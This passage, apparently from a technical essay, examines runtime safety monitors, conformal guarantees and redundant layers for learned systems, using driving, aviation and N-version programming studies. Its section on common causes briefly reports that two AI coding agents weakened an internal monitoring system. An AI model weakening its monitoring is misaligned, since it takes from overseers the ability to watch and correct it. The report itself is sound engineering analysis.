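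Better engineering may not close this gap. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that rely on a network's uncertainty or on how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. A network may be uncertain about a familiar scene, such as a distant shape that could be a person or a post, yet certain about a kind of object that was not in its training data. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove this mismatch.

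There is also no natural line between usual and unusual inputs, so someone has to decide, for example, how bright is too bright. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) explains that benchmarks for these detectors commonly fix in advance which data count as familiar. This complicates the use of novelty detectors to catch unforeseen failures. Their main appeal is that they need no list of hazards, but testing one requires somebody to choose a set of unusual inputs.

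### What the benchmarks found, then and now

Early results were poor. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets and concluded that they were "no more accurate than a random monitor". One reconstructed each image using what it had learned from familiar ones, one checked the network's internal values, and one adjusted the network's confidence scores.

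Performance was also erratic. The reconstruction monitor did very well on traffic signs in heavy snow, but worse than chance on the same signs in heavy fog. On ordinary images, every monitor made the system worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the traffic sign classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, because the monitors cancelled many correct answers. The classifier had only about 100,000 weights, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

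Newer monitors that predict errors clearly beat chance. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors for two driving networks, one that maps the lanes around the car and one that plans its path. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors reached 0.825 for serious lane errors and 0.924 for planned paths that were more than two metres off on average.

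For the lane network, predictors trained on examples of failure did better than novelty scores, which reached at most 0.729. That fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues. Surprisingly, access to the networks' internal values brought no measurable benefit. For the planner, the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path were enough. This helps anyone who must monitor a network without access to its internals, but the errors were common ones. After the lane monitor discarded the 40% of frames it rated riskiest, the network was still wrong on 23% of the rest.

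The monitor in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) goes further and predicts collisions. It combines the messages that pass between the perception, prediction, planning and control modules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of safe frames in a simulator, it recognised up to 37.8 percentage points more of the frames leading to a collision than the best earlier monitor did. Cheng and colleagues also search the simulator for situations that the monitor gets wrong, and retrain it on them. This is a sensible way to find blind spots, though it can only find those that arise in the simulator.

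### Why rare errors produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a learned component makes one dangerous error in every 100,000 decisions, and its monitor detects 99% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless decisions. This performance would be far better than anything in the runway experiment.

Over ten million decisions, the component makes 100 dangerous errors. The monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms:

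- true alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If the component makes ten decisions a second, ten million decisions take about 278 hours, with a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. People respond poorly to alarms that are so frequent and so often false, and a car that braked hard at each one would itself be dangerous.

Catching more errors would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because a monitor that caught all 100 errors would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. Improving the learned component lowers the share further. If it made a tenth as many dangerous errors, the monitor would raise about ten true alarms and still 10,000 false ones.

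Current monitors perform far worse than the one in the example. If the risk scores of good and bad decisions follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.924 catches about 14% of the bad decisions when designers allow false alarms on only 0.1% of the good ones. At ten frames a second, the 5% false alarm rate in the *EvoEye* tests would mean one false alarm every two seconds.

Monitors can be unreliable even when unsafe cases are common. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path contradicts the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Of 100 cases, 9 were unsafe. When people compared the paths with the reasoning by hand, only 27% of the contradictions they marked were in unsafe cases, since many contradictions are harmless. Other monitors, which ignored the reasoning, flagged between none and four of the nine unsafe cases. In two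 of the nine, the unsafe path matched the reasoning, so even a perfect check for contradictions would have missed them.

False alarms tend to come in clusters because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so there may be fewer separate interruptions than calculated. Designers can also require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, which removes brief false alarms but delays the reaction.

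Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, propose a monitor that estimates how accurate a road sign classifier is in the current conditions. If estimated accuracy is above 70%, the car drives normally. Between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person. The intermediate response makes false alarms more tolerable, because slowing down needlessly is much less disruptive than braking hard needlessly. However, they train the monitor on images with artificial haze and blur, so someone first has to identify the conditions that might make the classifier less accurate.

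### What conformal prediction guarantees

Unlike these monitors, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about how often it will be wrong, probably the strongest statistical guarantee available for a learned component. The guarantee applies to any network, assumes no particular distribution of errors, and holds with limited data.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. Engineers keep back n cases that the network has not trained on, called the calibration set. For each one they calculate a score that measures how wrong the network was, such as its error in metres when locating a runway. They choose an acceptable failure probability α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score at position k as the threshold q, where:

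k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". The guarantee for the next case is then:

probability that its score is at most q ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 4 metres, the network's next error has at least a 99% probability of being 4 metres or less. A monitor could then check whether an error of 4 metres would still leave the aircraft safely lined up.

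The proof starts by ranking the new case together with the 999 old ones by score. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The chance that it lands in the lowest 990 is then 990 in 1,000, and ties can only raise that chance.

Engineers can also apply the method to the alarm itself. They collect past failures, look at the risk score the monitor gave each one, and set the alarm threshold low enough to catch k of them. With 99 failures and α = 5%, k is 95. The monitor will then miss the next failure with a probability of at most 5%, provided that failure resembles the earlier ones. The method does not limit the number of false alarms.

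*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a proof of concept for a monitor designed to warn test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. The monitor combines conformal prediction with a model of the aircraft's motion.

Setting a threshold that errors very rarely exceed takes a lot of data. For α = 1 in 100,000, engineers need at least 99,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the largest error among them. With fewer cases, k exceeds n and the method gives no finite threshold.

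Like a single coverage figure, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 5% of landings take place in rain, the network could exceed the threshold in 0.5% of dry landings and 10.5% of wet ones, and the overall rate would still be 1%. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) address the same problem in field data by dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimating the failure rate for each. This shows which situations have high failure rates, but it leaves less data for each estimate, and engineers have to choose in advance which conditions to distinguish.

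### Why the guarantee leaves out the unforeseen

The proof depends on the new case being like the old ones, a condition called exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same whatever order the cases come in. An unforeseen failure typically comes from a situation that is missing from the calibration set. The theorem then no longer applies, because the new score may not be equally likely to fall anywhere among the others and could be far above all of them.

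Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, say that exchangeability is difficult to verify and often violated in practice, and that most repairs need some prior information about how conditions will change. Their method uses new, unlabelled data to estimate how much protection is lost. This could help with a gradual change, such as the arrival of winter, because a fleet can collect data as the change happens, but it would be of little use for the first encounter with something new.

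A car or robot can also break the premise by changing its behaviour in response to its own safety margins. This changes the situations it meets, so the old calibration data may no longer represent them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* adds an allowance for this. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related failure in models that keep adapting during operation, where the scores the monitor relies on can stop being exchangeable.

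*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined a case outside engineering, following eight supply chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, from February to July 2020. Although all eight faced the same disruption, the share of cases within the guaranteed bounds fell by less than 1% for some and by more than 70% for others. Standard tests detected the change in the data for all eight tasks, but the test results were almost unrelated to how badly each guarantee failed. Detecting the change therefore did little to identify which predictions to distrust.

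### An alarm has to come in time

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes before the system leaves the states that its fallback can recover from. Cheng and colleagues report median warning times of 2.8 and 4.2 seconds before a collision in their two kinds of simulated traffic.

Whether 2.8 seconds is enough depends on speed and grip. The car in the earlier braking example, which brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, can stop in time from any speed up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). On a slippery road, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit is 15 m/s (54 km/h). The 2.8 seconds is a median, so half of the warnings gave less time. If designers wait for five consecutive alarms at ten frames a second, they lose another 0.4 seconds.

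Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based system that requires the driver to pay attention, includes a monitor meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor. NHTSA (2026) reviewed crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, and found that the system had failed to detect the poor visibility or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and reports that in each of these the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

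The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). Tesla has updated the monitor, and the company's own analysis suggests that the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Poor visibility is one of the easier cases, because glare and dust affect the whole image and a monitor can check for them before any obstacle appears. The car can then slow down, which shortens the distance it needs to stop. The monitor may get no such warning before the learned component misreads a sign or overlooks a pedestrian in clear weather.

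## Do several layers multiply their reliability?

Suppose two separately built monitors each fail on one demand in 1,000, and either can prevent the accident. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on only one demand in a million, and a third such monitor would reduce that to one in a billion. This would make rare accidents much easier to deal with, because engineers can realistically test a layer to one failure in 1,000 demands, but rarely to one in a million.

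Regulators have relied on this multiplication. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, recalls that the Sizewell B nuclear plant needed protection that would fail on no more than one demand in ten million. The original plan allowed the software system one failure in 10,000 demands and the hard-wired system one in 1,000. The regulators were not confident enough in the software figure and accepted only a weaker figure of one in 1,000. They licensed the plant after a reassessment rated the hard-wired system ten times more reliable, which brought the product back to one in ten million.

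By 2007, nobody had reported a software failure in operation there. But reactors rarely need their protection systems. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) assumes two demands a year in a similar example. At that rate, a decade without failure is only 20 successes, which is very weak evidence for a failure rate of one in ten million.

The correct rule for two layers is:

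P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If two monitors each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But if the second monitor fails on a tenth of the demands on which the first fails, both fail once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often.

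### Separately written programs fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Supporters assumed that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and each program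 got a different set so that a common one would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

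Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line both when the angle between them is 0 degrees and when it is 180. This last mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several mistakes with others.

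Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment after its publication in 1986. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson were careful to conclude only that the method may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that it is useless.

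Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, replacing the students with AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs themselves. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 language models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

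Using a different agent or a different language did not prevent this. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

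Redundancy still helped, because a majority vote can correct a mistake that only one program makes. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, most of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which had caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48 programs. More than one group in 20 still failed 419 times, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same inputs, which voting cannot correct.

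### Some demands are harder than others

Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a simple model of this, which also applies to monitors.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a layer, chosen at random from all those that developers might have built, fails on demand x. It measures how difficult that demand is. If two teams work separately, the probability that both of their layers fail on this particular demand is θ(x) × θ(x). The overall probability of joint failure is therefore the average of θ² over all demands. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread:

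P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, so in this model two layers never do better than the simple product. They match it only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two layers fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each layer then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. The first layer fails only on hard demands, so whenever it fails, the second has a 10% chance of failing too.

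In all four cases below, a single layer fails on one demand in 1,000:

| How difficulty is spread | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All demands are equally hard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 10% are hard, and each layer fails on 1% of those | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1% are hard, and each layer fails on 10% of those | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
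| 0.1% are hard, and every layer fails on all of those | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing each layer on its own gives the same result in every row, so it cannot show which row applies. In the extreme case, the last row, extra layers add nothing. An unforeseen failure can come close to this case if every team has left out the same hazard.

A majority vote can make errors more likely. If 60% of possible programs get a certain input wrong, a majority vote among three of them will get it wrong about 65% of the time. By contrast, when either of two protective layers can act alone, adding the second cannot increase the number of missed demands, but it can add false alarms.

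Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at the very low failure rates critical systems need. Confirming that two layers fail together only once in a million demands would take millions of demands, and anyone who could run that many could measure how often the pair fails together directly, without assuming independence.

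### A better driver can make its monitor less effective

The same problem affects a learned driver and its monitor, but here developers also keep retraining the driver. They would like to measure the monitor's coverage once, by extensive simulation, and then estimate the accident rate of each new version by multiplying the driver's demand rate by the share of demands the monitor misses. This would take far less testing than measuring the accident rate of the whole car for every version.

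In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution "illusory" because coverage can change when developers retrain the driver. They looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator.

The driver was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to steering and braking. The monitor had no learned parts. It used lidar, which the driver did not use, to track obstacles and estimate their relative speed, and it braked hard if the car came too close to stop normally. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version on 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 trips, each with four levels of traffic and four random variations.

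In each scenario, the car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the driver's recorded actions with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so that it was tested on the hazard that had caused the crash. If the monitor could have braked at any time, an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough to avoid that hazard.

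With the lightest traffic, the driver's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.95 per kilometre at the first stage to 0.29 at the fifth. The monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The second and fifth stages, which had the two safest drivers, show the effect best:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, stage 2 → stage 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → stage 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, stage 2 → stage 5 |
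|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In every kind of traffic, the stage 5 driver was the safer driver on its own but crashed more often with the monitor. The difference was largest with extra vehicles, where it had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor.

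The figures for standard traffic help to explain this. At stage 2, the driver would have crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, which prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre and missed 0.12. At stage 5, it prevented about 0.165 and missed 0.125. The extra training had removed more than half of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but had not reduced the number it missed. The driver had learned to handle the easy hazards, which the monitor was already catching.

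If coverage had stayed at its measured stage 2 level, there would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so a prediction based on constant coverage would have been 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues say that little can be generalised from these numbers. The simulated car was far worse than any real one, crashing every few kilometres at best, and it was still improving quickly when they stopped training it. A mature driving system in a real car may behave differently. The replay left out the effects of needless braking, so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. The study also counted a scrape against a fence the same as a collision with pedestrians. The researchers present the study as proof that the effect exists, and say that it doesn't show whether the effect is common or rare in real cars.

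The study also has only one series of training stages and gives no margins of error. Each driver had at most 600 crashes in each kind of traffic, so chance could easily explain the 4% difference in standard traffic. The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is probably too large to be due to chance. The study appears to have no published replication, which is surprising given how many companies retrain learned drivers under a fixed monitor.

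Even so, one example is enough to refute the assumption that coverage stays constant. Terrosi and colleagues point out that developers therefore have to test the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver. This is much more work than testing them separately. Ferreira and colleagues also recommend evaluating a monitor inside the system it serves, and cite a study in which driving simulations exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed.

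Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the driver would make the problem worse. It might, because the driver would learn to avoid the same hazards the monitor can detect. The driver would still become safer on its own, but the monitor would add less protection.

### Making the layers fail on different demands

Engineers can respond by making the layers deliberately different. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty model to teams that use different methods, so that a demand that is hard for one layer may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Rushby give the resulting formula:

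P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of θA and θB

θA and θB are the difficulties of a demand for layers A and B. The covariance is positive if the two layers tend to find the same demands hard, and negative if each tends to be good at what the other finds hard. In theory, then, two different layers can do better than the simple product.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard for a camera-based monitor and 1% are hard for a lidar-based monitor, and each fails on 10% of its own hard demands and on no others. If the same demands are hard for both, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, as before. If none are hard for both, they never fail together. If a tenth of the camera's hard demands are also hard for the lidar, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, which is ten times as often as the one in a million that multiplying their failure rates gives. To match that figure, the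 overlap must be no more than one in a hundred.

This is a strong reason to use different sensors. Darkness, for example, hampers a camera but not a lidar. Perception Simplex checks a learned detector with lidar and a geometric algorithm, so both the sensor and the method differ. But heavy rain and spray can affect both cameras and lidar, and an unusual object may be hard to detect by any method. The overlap in failures may be much more than one in a hundred, and engineers would need to measure it.

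The kind of difference between layers also matters. Nuclear plants use protection channels that measure physically different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Ron and colleagues varied the programming language and the agent, but the specification stayed the same and the language models shared much of their training data. The same geometrical mistake appeared across agents and languages.

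The service record is encouraging but hard to convert into a reliability figure. Littlewood and Rushby noted in 2012 that Airbus flight control systems with deliberately different software had flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. However, Knight and Leveson cite a finding that about half of the European systems with redundant software contained common faults. Both can be true, because a system may never receive the input that triggers a common fault.

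### Common causes

Layers can also fail together because they share a part or an idea. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 lost power in two of its four engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby trace how the fuel problem got past several layers.

Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks. They compared their health, and the healthier one sent the commands. Both had known faults, but the aircraft was still allowed to fly with them. The computer that the system chose as healthier calculated the right commands, but a fault stopped it from sending any to the pumps.

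A separate device monitored the fuel level and generated a warning. But the computer that displays warnings ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew found the problem only after the engines stopped, and landed in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby consider this essentially a common-cause failure. The designers misunderstood how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy, and they built that mistake into both the pumping system and the warning system. Adding redundant computers would not have corrected it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it would have been better to monitor how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, because such a monitor would have triggered much earlier, with little risk of false alarms.

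Common causes can also come from outside the vehicle. A city-wide power cut, such as San Francisco's, can leave many driverless cars needing help at once and overload the remote staff. A capable AI agent may also weaken its own monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents did this in October 2026.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

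Littlewood and Rushby have another way of making multiplication valid, which is to multiply different quantities. They pair a complex channel, A, with a channel B so simple that it may contain no dangerous design fault at all. They call B "possibly perfect". For A, they use the probability pA that it fails on a random demand. For B, they use the probability pB that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then:

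P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

A and B can both fail only if B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is fixed once its designers finish it, and does not depend on which demand arrives. Learning that B is imperfect therefore does not make the next demand more likely to be hard for A, so multiplying the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect gives an upper bound on the probability that both fail.

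The bound is useful for learned components because it does not depend on which hazards the driver creates. It already assumes that an imperfect B catches nothing. Retraining the driver changes pA but cannot invalidate the bound in the way it invalidated the constant-coverage prediction in Terrosi and colleagues' study. However, the bound requires a B that could plausibly be perfect, which rules out their lidar monitor because it missed about a quarter of the crashes even at its best.

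In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's opinions about them may be linked. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, the assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something has defeated both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + PA × PB

PA and PB are now the assessor's own estimates. Littlewood and Rushby consider one in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for C, one in 1,000 for PA and one in 100 for PB. Multiplying PA by PB also gives one in 100,000, and adding C brings the total to two in 100,000.

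If engineers improved both channels until PA and PB were each one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million. The total would still be about one in 100,000, because C, the common-cause probability, would not have changed. Once both channels are good, improving either one further barely changes the total. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a common-cause probability below one in 100,000.

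An assessor can avoid C with a method that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of being imperfect is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds even if the two opinions are linked, but 15% doubt is a lot for a critical system. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but linked opinions remain a problem there too.

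A claim of perfection is plausible only for very simple systems. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs yes or no. It has only a few lines of code, and people have checked them very thoroughly. They also accept a claim that a program will never fail in certain dangerous ways, if a formal proof rules those failures out. Ideally, an assessor would estimate the probability of perfection from how often similar programs had turned out to be free of faults, but Bertolino and Strigini report that nobody was collecting such statistics.

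A claim that a system is perfect is most useful when the system will be used for a long time. Bertolino and Strigini consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over 30 years. A system that fails on average once in ten million flights has about a 30% chance of failing at least once in that time. If the system has a 90% probability of being perfect, the chance of any failure is at most 10%, however many flights the airliners make.

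The remaining 10% can be very bad, however, because the probability of perfection does not measure how an imperfect system behaves. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Every car in a fleet normally runs the same monitor, so if the monitor is imperfect, all the cars have the fault at once. A one in 1,000 chance of imperfection is then a one in 1,000 chance that every car has a bad monitor, not a sign that one car in 1,000 has one. Realistic tests are still useful, since even a few will expose a monitor that nearly always fails.

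For a monitor over a working controller, such as a learned driver, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound:

accident rate ≤ M + (failure rate of the controller) × (probability that the monitor is imperfect)

M is the rate of accidents caused by parts that the learned driver and the monitor share, such as sensors. If the driver creates 100 demands per million kilometres and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the second term is 0.1 accidents per million kilometres. That would be a tenth of the rate that 99% coverage allows, which is one accident per million kilometres.

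Even a perfect monitor checks only the property its designers chose, which may be a poor sign of the danger, as the roll-rate limit was on Flight 903. How well the property matches the danger varies from one demand to another, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a matter of reliability, which the claim of perfection does not cover.

A pressure limit in a chemical vessel matches the danger closely, so a possibly perfect monitor makes good sense there. In a car, the part of the monitor that compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance is simple enough to be perfect. But the lidar may not get enough returns from a child in heavy rain, and the same rain may be why the learned driving system missed the child.

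## When does a safety layer cause the accident?

A safety layer needs enough power to override whatever is going wrong, so it can do harm if it acts at the wrong moment. The last term of the accident-rate equation covers the resulting accidents. In the earlier driverless car example, these were rear-end collisions after needless braking.

Four investigations, two of aircraft and two of cars, describe other ways protection can go wrong. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigators rarely report on journeys where the same layers prevented an accident.

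### False data and a powerful protector

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when its flight computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The Airbus A330 had envelope protection, software that overrides the pilots to keep the aircraft within safe limits. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the software lowers the nose.

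The real angle was a safe 2.3 degrees, but one of the three units that supply this measurement had begun to send brief spikes of 50.6 degrees. The computers compared the three units, which should have kept the spikes out. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated, and ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how they got through:

1. The first spike differed sharply from the other units' readings, so the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
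2. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers assumed that the next readings were valid. A second spike happened to be in progress.
3. They averaged 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from another unit and got about 26 degrees.
4. Two protective functions responded. One moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the aircraft, by 4 degrees and the other by 6, and the movements added up.
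5. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect.

The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft pitched down again 2 minutes and 41 seconds later, though less violently. By then a fault monitor had taken control from the first flight computer, but the replacement computer processed the same data in the same way.

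Airbus had not fully considered the possibility of one unit sending frequent spikes, although it had assessed the chance of two units failing together and judged it extremely improbable. The flaw went unnoticed in peer reviews, a formal safety assessment, simulations and tests.

The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down of this kind in over 28 million flight hours. Certification rules allowed a "hazardous" failure, the second most severe class, up to about once in ten million flight hours, so the A330 still met its safety target after the accident.

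### Two layers working against each other

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added an automatic correction called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

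On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully correct the last few. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

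On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain partly corrected it. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS acted again. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric switches while the aircraft was still nose-heavy.

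The flight recorder shows two brief electric corrections about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds after the corrections, MCAS acted once more, the nose went down, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing followed guidance from the US regulator in assuming that pilots would easily recognise the movement and take "immediate action". Boeing therefore rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

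Boeing had tested the assumption in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings distracted the pilots from the problem they had to solve, which the same false reading had caused.

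Pilots could intervene successfully. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. After several unwanted stabiliser movements, they used the cutout switches, adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. But of the three crews that faced this fault, only one saved the aircraft, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

The protections that went wrong on these aircraft had no learned components. MCAS and the A330's protection were conventional programs with written specifications, and runtime assurance relies on protectors of this kind. The accidents show that such protectors can be dangerous even when engineers know exactly what they are supposed to do.

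The aviation cases cannot show how often a monitor in a self-driving car would act wrongly, because the sensor faults on these flights were rare, whereas ambiguous readings are routine on a crowded street.

### Layers removed to avoid false alarms and conflicts

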